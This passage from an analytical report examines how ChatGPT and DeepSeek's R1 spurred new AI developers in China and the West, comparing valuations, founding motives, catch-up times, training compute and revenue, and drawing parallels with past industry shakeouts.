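Meinhardt and colleagues say R1 appealed to people because it was free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many tasks, although it was not the best model for every purpose. Its licence also mattered, because it let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, whereas DeepSeek had limited large-scale commercial use of V3 a month earlier. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models based on Qwen and Llama, which people could run on much less powerful machines.

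For other Chinese start-ups this was worse than the price war. A company whose model was weaker than R1 now had to charge for it while the better one was free. Baidu could wait longer than most, but it changed course too. It released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, although Li had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models.

Chip limits help explain the design of R1 and its successors. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has a trillion and uses 32 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, like Inkling, a design that gets more out of scarce chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu also tended to put their compute into one flagship model at a time, whereas Alibaba, with its own data centres, could keep up a whole range. Models still grew despite the limits, and Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July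 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. But developers need chips to serve customers as well as to train models, and demand for K3 strained Moonshot's computing capacity, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

Open weights partly solve this problem, because other companies can run the model on their own chips. Releasing them also attracts attention abroad, which is valuable to a little-known laboratory, and fits the government's long-standing support for open source software. In 2023 many Chinese laboratories were building on Llama, but in September 2025, 63% of the new adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, were based on Chinese originals. That month Qwen also overtook Llama as the site's most downloaded family.

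Downloads bring in no money by themselves, though. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3 to try to earn some money from its use, and was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about sharing the revenue if they hosted the model.

### What happened to the start-ups

The Chinese press nicknamed six of the start-ups the "tigers": Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. DeepSeek was not among them. Baichuan and 01.AI have since dropped out of general-purpose models, according to DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026), which links the tigers' separate paths to DeepSeek's impact. The other four and DeepSeek still train their own models. Most of the valuations below come from 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026).

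| Company | Model released in 2026 | Stock market | Value, with date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | planning to list in Shanghai | $71 billion, August 2026 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | listed in Hong Kong, January 2026 | $67 billion, August 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | reported to have filed in Hong Kong, September 2026 | about $50 billion, August 2026 |
| MiniMax | H3 | listed in Hong Kong, January 2026 | about $15 billion, August 2026 |
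| StepFun | Step 3.7 Flash | Hong Kong listing on hold, December 2026 | up to $12 billion, proposed, June 2026 |
| Baichuan | left general-purpose models | – | – |
| 01.AI | left general-purpose models | – | – |

DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot are the start-ups with the best claim to be frontier developers. In June 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to rank in the top three worldwide on a major benchmark (Shen, 2026, *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*).

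The three have chosen different strategies. Moonshot focused on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In its technical report for Kimi K3, Moonshot admits that it had neglected this stage because letting earlier models think for longer had brought quick gains and hidden the problem. The company had reason to want a new approach because Anthropic had named it in a dispute over where Moonshot's models got their abilities, and distillation remains a sensitive subject for Chinese developers selling abroad.

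Zhipu kept the same base model for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and spent more on reinforcement learning, training the model on longer and more varied tasks. Many of its customers are Chinese government bodies and companies that run the model on their own machines, often with Chinese chips, so a much larger model would be harder to sell. DeepSeek designs its models together with the systems that run them, including Chinese hardware, and is reportedly looking into a chip of its own.

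MiniMax and StepFun are further from this contest. MiniMax's H3 generates short videos with sound, according to *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026). StepFun, which former Microsoft executive Jiang Daxin founded in Shanghai in 2023, builds its models into other companies' phones and cars, and says they are in more than 42 million devices. In July 2026 it announced its own phone. It reasons that a programmer can easily switch to a cheaper online model, while a carmaker cannot readily replace a model it has built into the dashboard.

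Revenue remains small. In August 2026, 虎嗅网 estimated, partly from market rumours, that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot together were earning a little over $2 billion a year from AI, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. On that estimate, investors were valuing the three companies at roughly 90 times their yearly revenue. Moonshot's share of the revenue was about $300 million, based on the June figure in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its valuation had been about $4 billion as recently as December 2025.

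Such prices make sense only if revenue grows very fast, and the companies need the money before that growth arrives. According to investor-meeting notes that circulated widely in China, Liang said he hoped to spend DeepSeek's money within six months. By October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion more, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026).

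Yan's forecast of five companies now looks somewhat low. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful open models in December 2025, including large firms such as Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes how big companies from other parts of the technology industry are now developing their own models, and compares the trend to Apple, DoorDash and the games company Epic doing the same in America. The food-delivery company Meituan already had one of the top open models in late 2025. The shakeout removed weak start-ups, but wealthy companies from neighbouring industries took some of their places.

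### Who paid

China's large technology firms backed the start-ups while competing with them. Alibaba developed its own Qwen models and also put billions of dollars into at least five of the leading start-ups. Alibaba and Tencent both own stakes in Zhipu and Moonshot, and Tencent has also invested in StepFun and in DeepSeek's latest funding round. Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider, so it can profit when customers run a rival's model on its cloud.

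The start-ups have far less to spend than their backers. Tencent and Alibaba together spent about 120 billion yuan (roughly $17 billion) on AI infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026, about thirty times what Zhipu raised when it listed in Hong Kong.

Local governments have been investors, hosts and customers. A Shanghai state investment company invested in StepFun in 2024, and state bodies also funded Zhipu. Beijing's concentration of capital, talent and official support has drawn Moonshot and Zhipu, according to DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026). By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems.

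Meinhardt and colleagues found that the state mostly helped indirectly, by training engineers, paying for university research and helping to build computing centres. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before it succeeded. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the state planned the boom in models.

The central government has since become more involved in AI companies. In June 2026, DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its first outside funding, partly to keep researchers whom rivals were trying to hire. Commercial investors received no voting rights and agreed not to sell their shares for five years. The state's national AI fund received voting rights and could sell at any time, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China's AI IPO Rush* (2026). Moonshot had to replace its overseas holding company with a Chinese one before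 it could apply to list. In April 2026, regulators were considering requiring technology firms to get official approval before accepting American investment.

Political backing can also become a liability. According to 鉅亨網's *#階躍星辰 新聞*, Reuters reported on 4 December 2026 that StepFun had suspended its planned Hong Kong listing after Shanghai's Communist Party secretary fell in an anti-corruption investigation. Regulators were widening their review of the technology investments he had supported.

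## Did the demonstrations cause these companies to be founded?

Most of these companies were probably founded sooner, and with far more money, because of ChatGPT. It is less clear that ChatGPT gave the founders the idea. The founders of Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab had built large models and already knew what the technology could do. But they needed help from investors, customers and officials, most of whom did not know this before ChatGPT.

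### How a demonstration leads to new companies

A demonstration can encourage newcomers just by proving that something works. A laboratory that spends millions on an untried method may get nothing for it, and that risk shrinks once someone else has succeeded. GPT-3 had this effect on Google and DeepMind in 2020. Both already had the engineers, data and chips to build a similar model. According to *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, they seem not to have realized how useful such a model would be, or how predictably larger ones would improve. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) includes a timeline showing that other developers announced a cluster of models of similar size about a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

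ChatGPT added evidence of demand. Mistral AI's *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo* (2024), which the company's founders wrote for investors in the spring of 2023, begins by noting that ChatGPT had "suddenly demonstrated" the power of generative AI to the public. It cites a forecast that the market would grow elevenfold between 2022 and 2030. The founders had also studied what customers might dislike about OpenAI's product. Businesses had to send private data to a model they could not inspect, and Italy had just banned ChatGPT over its handling of data. A newcomer could therefore learn from ChatGPT both that a market existed and which customer needs OpenAI was not meeting.

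Investors reacted quickly. Taylor (2023), in *A.I. company raises record $113 million just a month after being founded*, reported that Mistral raised its €105 million seed round with no product and hardly any staff. The founders had expected to need another 200 million in the third quarter of 2024 to train models better than GPT-4, but they raised €385 million in December 2023, at least six months early. Investment also grew across AI generally. *Mistral AI* (Burton and Maini, 2025) puts investment in AI companies at about $392 billion in the four years before ChatGPT and $357 billion in the two and a half years after it, or nearly 50% more per year. AI's share of venture funding rose from about 19% to 35%.

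A successful product also raises the value of the people who know how to build one. Mistral's founders told investors that the few researchers with this experience were now the "limiting factor" for new companies. One investor said this scarcity was a key reason for backing Mistral, according to *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral* (Smith and Lewin, 2023).

The same reasoning later helped the neolabs. In *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze*, Likomanova, of the venture firm Radical Ventures, explains that some investors now treat elite researchers as an asset in their own right. Even if a neolab never sells anything, a large technology company may want its team, so the investors can hope to get some of their money back. Radical has stakes in AI start-ups, including Periodic Labs, so Likomanova is well placed to know how these investors think, but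 also has an interest in making their bets sound safe.

Finally, a demonstration can alarm governments. Mistral's founders called Europe's lack of a serious contender "a major geopolitical issue", and their founding team included Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs. Likomanova says worries about depending on foreign models have helped Mistral and Canada's Cohere raise money. But foreign industrial companies led Mistral's largest rounds. ASML led the 2025 round, and Samsung Electronics led a €3 billion round in September 2026 that valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, according to the profile *Arthur Mensch* on CEOInterviews.AI.

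### What else a newcomer needs

A company that knew a product would sell still needed the means to build it. Cottier found that the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 was compute, followed by expertise. Data and ideas were smaller obstacles, because data was cheap by comparison and researchers had published most of the important methods.

The cost of building a large language model was also falling. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including failed attempts and early experiments. Two years later Meta built OPT, its copy of GPT-3, for about $6 million in total, with a core team of 11 people, compared with 25 for GPT-3. Better chips, published research and free training software all helped. Cottier thought that an organisation with about $10 million for compute could copy GPT-3 with only about four people, who would need two years of relevant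 experience between them. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that by the time ChatGPT appeared, a well-funded start-up with a few of the right staff could have matched the GPT-3 of 2020. Matching OpenAI's newest model would probably have been much more expensive. Mistral's founders believed that GPT-4 had cost a few hundred million dollars.

Mistral entered the field for less than that. Lample and Lacroix had led work on Llama at Meta, and Mensch had been a lead author of Chinchilla, a DeepMind project on getting the best model from a given amount of compute. In an interview with the investor Elad Gil, *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, Mensch said the company started with no chips and trained its first model on about 500, in roughly four months. The founders had planned to rent chips from cloud companies, so they did not need to build a data centre first. Llama's open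 weights also helped. The founders saw many programmers building on its smallest version, judged that version not good enough, and set out to make a better model of the same size.

xAI's early staff included people who had worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, The Decoder (2023) reported. xAI also learned from OpenAI's finished products. Musk admitted in court in 2026 that his company had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, according to Semafor. Each new release from a leader leaves later entrants with more to work from.

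Chip makers and cloud companies have provided much of the money and compute. Thinking Machines Lab has secured a gigawatt of computing capacity built on Nvidia's chips, according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. These suppliers get back some of the money they invest as sales, and they also support the stronger firms. Google and Amazon have large stakes in Anthropic, and in late 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion more, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*.

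### What the founders said

The founding dates fit ChatGPT well for two of the four best-known Western entrants and poorly for the other two.

| Company | Founded | Months after ChatGPT | Main reason the founders gave | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | 4 | a rival to OpenAI and Google | Musk had decided that OpenAI was betraying its promise |
| Mistral | April 2023 | 5 | open models, and a European contender | Mensch had left DeepMind, and the others Meta |
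| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | 19 | work on safe superintelligence without commercial pressure | Sutskever had left OpenAI in May |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | 27 | AI that people can understand and use | Murati had left OpenAI in September |

Musk gave his reasons in a television interview in April 2023. He accused OpenAI of training its AI to lie and of becoming closed and profit-seeking, and said a Google co-founder did not take safety seriously. TechCentral reported him saying that he was "starting late" but would try to create "a third option". He also wanted an AI that would try to understand the universe, an aim he repeated when he presented xAI in July. Kyle Kosic, who had joined xAI from OpenAI, gave a simpler reason, saying that the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities". McBride and Metz (2023) quote both men in *Elon Musk asks why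 there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*.

Musk had incorporated xAI in March, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Wants to Build Own ChatGPT AI to Rival Microsoft and Google* (2023). In the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development. He may have wanted a pause and concluded that he would not get one. Altman had made a similar argument to him in 2015. A pause would also have given xAI time to catch up. It is not clear from the public record which motive mattered more.

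Fortune (2024) reported that ChatGPT's launch gave Mensch the idea for a company, but in the interview with Gil he said that he and his co-founders had always had it in mind. They were "waiting for the hour, and the hour came with GPT to some extent". By his account, ChatGPT changed the timing because it convinced them that they could hire a good team immediately. His own words are better evidence than a journalist's summary, although founders often describe their companies as long planned. He gave a separate reason for choosing France, telling an audience at École Polytechnique that the founders did not fully share the faith in technology fashionable in the western United States.

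Sutskever and his co-founders did not mention ChatGPT when they launched Safe Superintelligence. They wrote on the company's website that its business model would protect safety and progress from short-term commercial pressures, so that they could "scale in peace". They also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Sutskever had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, seven months before the launch (Fortune, 2024).

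Murati had led the release of ChatGPT, so she could hardly have learned from it that such a product was possible. Her company argued in its opening statement that scientists' understanding of frontier AI lagged behind its abilities, and promised to be open about its work, according to Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025). These are reasons to do a kind of research that she could in principle have done at OpenAI, but ChatGPT's success made it much easier to do elsewhere, with $2 billion from investors.

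### Other possible causes

Quarrels at OpenAI explain part of the pattern. Disagreements over safety led to both Anthropic's founding and the attempt to remove Altman, according to Axios, and the Anthropic split came well before ChatGPT. Musk had fallen out with the other founders even earlier, when they refused to give him control of OpenAI's planned for-profit company, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Yet he left the board in 2018 and did not start a rival for five years, although he could have afforded one.

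Musk changed his mind around the end of 2022, when he testified that he thought "wait a second, these guys are betraying their promise", as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*. That period includes the weeks before ChatGPT's release as well as those after it, and Musk was testifying in his own lawsuit, which OpenAI says he brought partly to help xAI. His testimony is consistent with ChatGPT having led him to act on an old grievance by founding xAI, but does not prove it.

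ChatGPT may also have caused some of the later quarrels. Likomanova argues that its success turned OpenAI from a research laboratory into a product company competing for market share, and that neolabs formed in response. Safe Superintelligence's promise to avoid commercial pressure fits this explanation well. If Likomanova is right, ChatGPT led to Safe Superintelligence's founding because it changed OpenAI, not because Sutskever learned anything about AI from it.

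Low interest rates are a weaker explanation. American rates were near zero until March 2022 and above 5% by the middle of 2023, so investors backed xAI and Mistral when capital was becoming more expensive. If low rates had been the main cause, the rush should have come in 2021. AI's growing share of venture funding shows that investors were moving towards AI in particular.

Insiders had known about scaling, the tendency of models to improve steadily as they grow, since at least 2020. At a workshop on GPT-3, one participant said the trend "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics", according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). This knowledge helps explain why people from a few laboratories founded so many of the new companies, and why they were confident. But they had known about scaling for more than two years before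 the rush began. National policy also came years earlier, since China published its AI plan in 2017 and the war of a hundred models started in 2023. Insider knowledge and national policy probably made the response to ChatGPT larger but were not enough to start it.

### How quickly rivals matched earlier advances

Another way to judge the effect of a demonstration is to measure how long other developers took to match it. Cottier did this for GPT-3. For later models, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared the first leading closed model of each period with the open models that followed, using a different set of tests for each period.

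| Capability first shown | Matched or beaten by | Months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, December 2020 | 7 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Meta's OPT, May 2022 | 23 |
| GPT-3.5, counted from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 | Meta's Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 20 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | an updated DeepSeek R1, May 2025 | 8.5 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 |
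| OpenAI's GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |

Gopher and OPT give such different figures for GPT-3 because they measure different things. DeepMind built Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, with its own large resources, then delayed publishing it by about nine months. Meta built OPT as a deliberate copy of GPT-3 and shared the weights with other researchers. A strong rival could therefore match GPT-3 within the year, but people outside the big laboratories waited almost two years for an equally good model they could run themselves.

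Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor in speeding up its imitators, ahead of donated compute and free software. This is the best direct evidence for the demonstration effect, though it rests on nine case studies and one researcher's judgement.

The later rows suggest that copying has become faster. Cloutier and colleagues say the time it takes halves with each period, as rivals work out what the leader has done and train on its outputs. However, three periods are too few to establish a trend, and developers can train their models to do well on public tests. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the combined score, but Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable for their own work. The times are also measured from a model's release, which can be months after its developer finished training it.

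The research group Epoch AI instead measures how far the best open models trail the best closed ones at a given time. It put the average gap at three months in an earlier analysis and four months in May 2026, so there is no sign that the gap is steadily shrinking. The gap also varies by skill. In hacking and other computer-security tasks, it was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

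Fast copying makes entry look more feasible to founders and investors. But every company in the table's second column already existed when the capability it matched first appeared. The figures show that demonstrations redirect the work of existing developers, but we can learn much less from them about whether demonstrations lead people to found new companies.

### Which companies would exist without ChatGPT?

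The answer depends on what would have happened instead. OpenAI nearly shelved ChatGPT in the autumn of 2022, so it could easily not have come out that November. But another chatbot or model would probably have impressed the public within a year. GPT-4 had finished training 218 days before its release in March 2023, according to Cloutier and colleagues, so OpenAI already had a much stronger model when ChatGPT came out. Google and Anthropic also had chatbots.

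Cottier similarly estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling, another developer would have made the same discoveries about six months later, with a 90% chance that the delay would have been between one and 18 months. That estimate is for a scientific result, and a hit product depends more on luck. Still, cancelling ChatGPT would probably have delayed the rush by months rather than prevented it.

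If no chatbot had become popular for several years, Anthropic and Zhipu would still exist, because they were already building large models before November 2022. Mistral's founders might well have started a company, since they had been considering it for some time, but they would probably not have raised €105 million in four weeks, and the company might have become a small research firm. xAI is more doubtful. Musk had the motive and the money from 2018 but did not found it until after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that he needed to see OpenAI succeed first.

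Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab are the hardest to judge. Anthropic's founding shows that senior researchers could leave OpenAI and start a rival without a popular chatbot to point to, so Sutskever or Murati might have done the same. But without ChatGPT, OpenAI would have been a different company, and they might never have wanted to leave. Investors would also have been much less likely to give either of them billions of dollars before seeing a product. The neolabs of 2025 and 2026 depended on ChatGPT even more, and without it most of them would probably not exist at anything like their present size.

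Without the demonstrations, some large technology companies in China would have kept developing language models, as they had since before 2022. The many Chinese firms that built a model mainly to avoid looking inactive would have had no reason to start.

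## How many of the new developers reached the frontier?

Two companies founded after ChatGPT's release, xAI and Moonshot, have trained models that came close to the best in the world, but neither has stayed that close. In mid-November 2026, the top three places on the Artificial Analysis index were held by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which were all building large models before ChatGPT. The newcomers' standing is different on other measures. By one estimate, xAI has used more training compute than OpenAI, but no newcomer comes near the leaders in revenue.

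### Rank on tests

The table shows each developer's position on the version of the index in use from October to early December 2026. The order at the top comes from Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* and later announcements, and several of the lower scores come from the firm's pages on *Kimi*, *SpaceXAI* and *Mistral*.

| Developer | Model | Score | Founded after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
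| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | no |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | second place; GPT-6 Astra had 57 | no |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | third place; Gemini 4 Carbon had 59 | no |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | yes |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 | no |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok 4.7 | 35 | yes |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling 2 Small | 31 | yes |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | 26 | yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | none released | – | yes |

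Four months earlier, the field had looked much more even. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported on 17 July that six developers had a model scoring above 50, up from two in early June. Claude Fable 5 scored 60, GPT-5.6 Sol 59, Kimi K3 57 and Grok 4.5 54, while Zhipu and Meta each had a model at 51. Google was not among the six. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Grok 4.6 at 61, two points behind the leader, and Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described SpaceX and Meta as back in the top tier.

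Artificial Analysis then moved to a harder set of tests, on which the same Grok 4.6 scores 31, according to its page on the model. Thinking Machines Lab's first Inkling fell from 41 to 12. The harder tests must account for these drops, since the models had not got worse. The old tests probably hid some differences between the strongest models, but the leaders probably also pulled away, as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and it may have been a real advance. It is hard to say how much each contributed to the gap between Grok and the leaders.

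Grok's price relative to its competitors also changed. In July, Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 per task, compared with $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. On the current tests, Grok 4.7 costs $7.77 per task at its highest setting. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cost of $6.24 for OpenAI's model, which scores 22 points higher. Musk had predicted in August that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models", and its lower score is a reason to be cautious about his similar prediction for Grok 5.

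Google's move from outside the six in July to third place in November matters as much as Grok's fall, because it shows that a developer with enough money, chips and researchers can fall behind and catch up. Rankings on any one day are therefore a poor guide to which developers will be at the frontier a year later.

### Months behind the leader

A gap in index points does not show how long a follower would need to catch up. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, on which GPT-5 has 150, and measures how long ago the leaders had a follower's current score. The four-month estimate for open models corresponds to an average gap of eight points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

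The estimated lag also depends on the method. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, gaining eight points would take nearly seven months, not four. The two figures can differ because progress comes in jumps. Just after a leader releases a much better model, the gap in points is wide even though the leader was recently at the follower's level.

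Epoch AI found that Chinese developers' best models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that set a new high on Epoch's index in that time came from the United States.

This can be consistent with Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. A small percentage gap can be a meaningful delay. On Epoch AI's scale, a year of progress is worth less than a tenth of the leader's score, so a 2.7% gap would be three to four months. Stanford used a different measure, so this is only an illustration.

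Developers tend to look better on tests they choose themselves. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published with it, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Outsiders' tests of particular skills show longer delays than Epoch AI's general figure. The British government's AI institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in hacking and other security tasks, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI found a delay of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

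Most of these figures fall between four and seven months, but they describe the best follower at each date, so a typical entrant is further behind.

### Training compute

Ranking developers by the number of arithmetic operations they used to train a model gives a very different order. The counts are estimates by Epoch AI, which labels those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute, in trillion trillion operations | Epoch AI score |
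|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Zhipu's GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 | 145 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

If these estimates are roughly right, xAI used more than seven times as much compute as OpenAI and got a slightly weaker model. Half a year later, Moonshot got a result similar to xAI's with about 1/85 as much compute. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the order of the last five models means little, but no plausible error could remove the difference in compute.

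Measured by training compute, xAI is the only newcomer in the table that reached the frontier, and DeepSeek is still below OpenAI's level of March 2023. This probably understates how close the Chinese companies are, because they came later and could learn from the leaders. Compute still matters as a sign of who has the resources to try something first. These estimates also leave out the failed runs and small experiments through which a developer finds out what works, and a company with few chips can run fewer of these.

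### Revenue and use

The gap is widest in revenue. 虎嗅网 estimated in August 2026 that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot together earned about 2% as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though Chinese developers do much better in downloads.

The leaders' revenue is also growing fast. In November 2025 Anthropic expected its revenue to reach a rate of $9 billion a year by the end of December, Axios reported. Nine months later, Anthropic and OpenAI together were bringing in more than $100 billion a year.

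A developer with little revenue but a strong model can still do harm by pushing others to hurry or by releasing weights that nobody can recall. Revenue is better evidence of which developers will still be able to compete in a few years.

### What keeps most entrants back

Most entrants cannot afford to train a frontier model. According to Axios, training one cost hundreds of millions of dollars in late 2025 and could soon approach $1 billion. Thinking Machines Lab's $2 billion seed round would have paid for only a few such runs, with nothing left for salaries, experiments or the computers that serve customers. Google and Meta can draw on advertising profits, while a start-up has to persuade investors to fund each new run.

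Even well-funded developers cannot always get chips quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' spending on equipment and buildings has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, and that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Newcomers compete for that capacity with the companies that own the data centres, so Nvidia's backing is especially valuable to neolabs. Chinese developers also face export controls.

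A newer obstacle to catching up is that the leading developers use their own models to do AI research. A model that writes code and runs experiments speeds up work on its successor, and its developer can use it before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before its release, and in that time rivals couldn't test it or train on its answers. Those months would have helped OpenAI more if GPT-4 had been good at AI research.

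Whether such a lead lasts depends on how quickly it reinforces itself and how quickly a follower imitates the leader. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models both. Better technology leads to wider use, which produces experience that improves the technology and income that pays for more hardware. As a much simplified example, if this feedback adds 20% to the leader's advantage each year and imitation removes 50%, the advantage shrinks by 30% a year. If the two rates are swapped, it grows by 30% a year, and a small early lead eventually becomes impossible to close.

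Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, and the lead became permanent in some but not in others. Automated research was enough to produce a permanent lead, but so were use and reinvestment without it. Sytsma also found that a follower gains far more by acting while the gap is small. The model describes two economies rather than a dozen companies, and it assumes AI can fully and reliably replace human workers. The simulations help identify which quantities to watch, but they don't establish which outcome is likely.

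So far, imitators have usually caught up quickly with individual leading models. GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. However, the lead can pass quickly between companies while staying within a small group.

### Companies that left

Three well-known American start-ups stopped competing to build frontier models in 2024, though none went bankrupt. All three were founded shortly before ChatGPT's release and raised large sums in the excitement that followed.

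Inflection, founded by Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. On 7 March 2024 it released a model that it said approached GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Less than two weeks later Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. That June Amazon hired the chief executive and much of the team of Adept, which built AI to operate ordinary software. In August Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left to found the chatbot company Character.AI, in a deal reportedly worth about $2.7 billion.

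In each case the large company hired the people it wanted and licensed the technology, while the start-up continued with a less ambitious goal. Such deals are quicker than buying a company and may attract less scrutiny from regulators, although Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's deal counted as a merger before clearing it.

Inflection's case suggests that a good model was not enough to keep a developer in the race. The company had talent, money and a result near the frontier, but few paying customers, and it would soon have needed much more money for its next model. Germany's Aleph Alpha reached a similar point in 2024 and turned from building large models to helping organisations use them. Later attempts have had mixed results. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, according to press reports, and hired Daniel Gross after Sutskever refused. xAI stayed in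 the race through its sale to SpaceX, which gave it a richer parent.

An exit does not necessarily reduce the number of serious developers. Suleyman's start-up stopped competing after Microsoft hired him, but Microsoft, which had far more compute and had relied mainly on OpenAI's models, began to compete by training more of its own.

### What happened in older industries

Young industries have often attracted far more firms than they could support. The economists Steven Klepper and Kenneth Simons traced several American cases, and the rounded figures below are based on their work.

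| Product | Producers at the peak | Producers later |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | about 275 in 1909 | 9 in 1941 |
| Tyres | about 275 in 1922 | about 50 by the late 1930s |
| Televisions | about 90 in 1951 | a handful of American firms by the 1980s |

Demand held up in these industries, and car sales rose enormously even as most carmakers disappeared. Klepper's explanation is that research costs about the same however many units a firm sells. A manufacturer that makes a million cars can spread the cost of a better process over far more cars than one that makes a thousand. Large firms therefore do more research, which lowers their costs and then prices, and small or late firms leave.

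This fits AI well, since a developer pays once to train a model and can then serve many customers with it. The survivors in earlier industries also often had relevant experience. Most of the leading television makers had previously made radios, and several of the best early car companies were started by people who had worked for other successful car companies. The founders of Anthropic and many neolabs had similar experience.

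The comparison with carmakers fails in some ways that matter for safety. People can keep using and modifying open weights after their developer closes, while a bankrupt carmaker stopped making cars. Carmakers also had to sell cars fairly soon, whereas Safe Superintelligence has spent more than two years without a product, and governments may support a national developer that the market would let fail. Distillation also lets a small developer acquire roughly most of a leading model's capability by training on its answers, and small carmakers had no similar way to copy Ford's factory. These differences should make an AI shakeout slower and less complete, although the cost of training pushes in the other direction. Even the car industry took three decades to go from its peak to nine firms, so four years of crowding in AI are weak evidence about the final number.

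### How many developers could affect a race?

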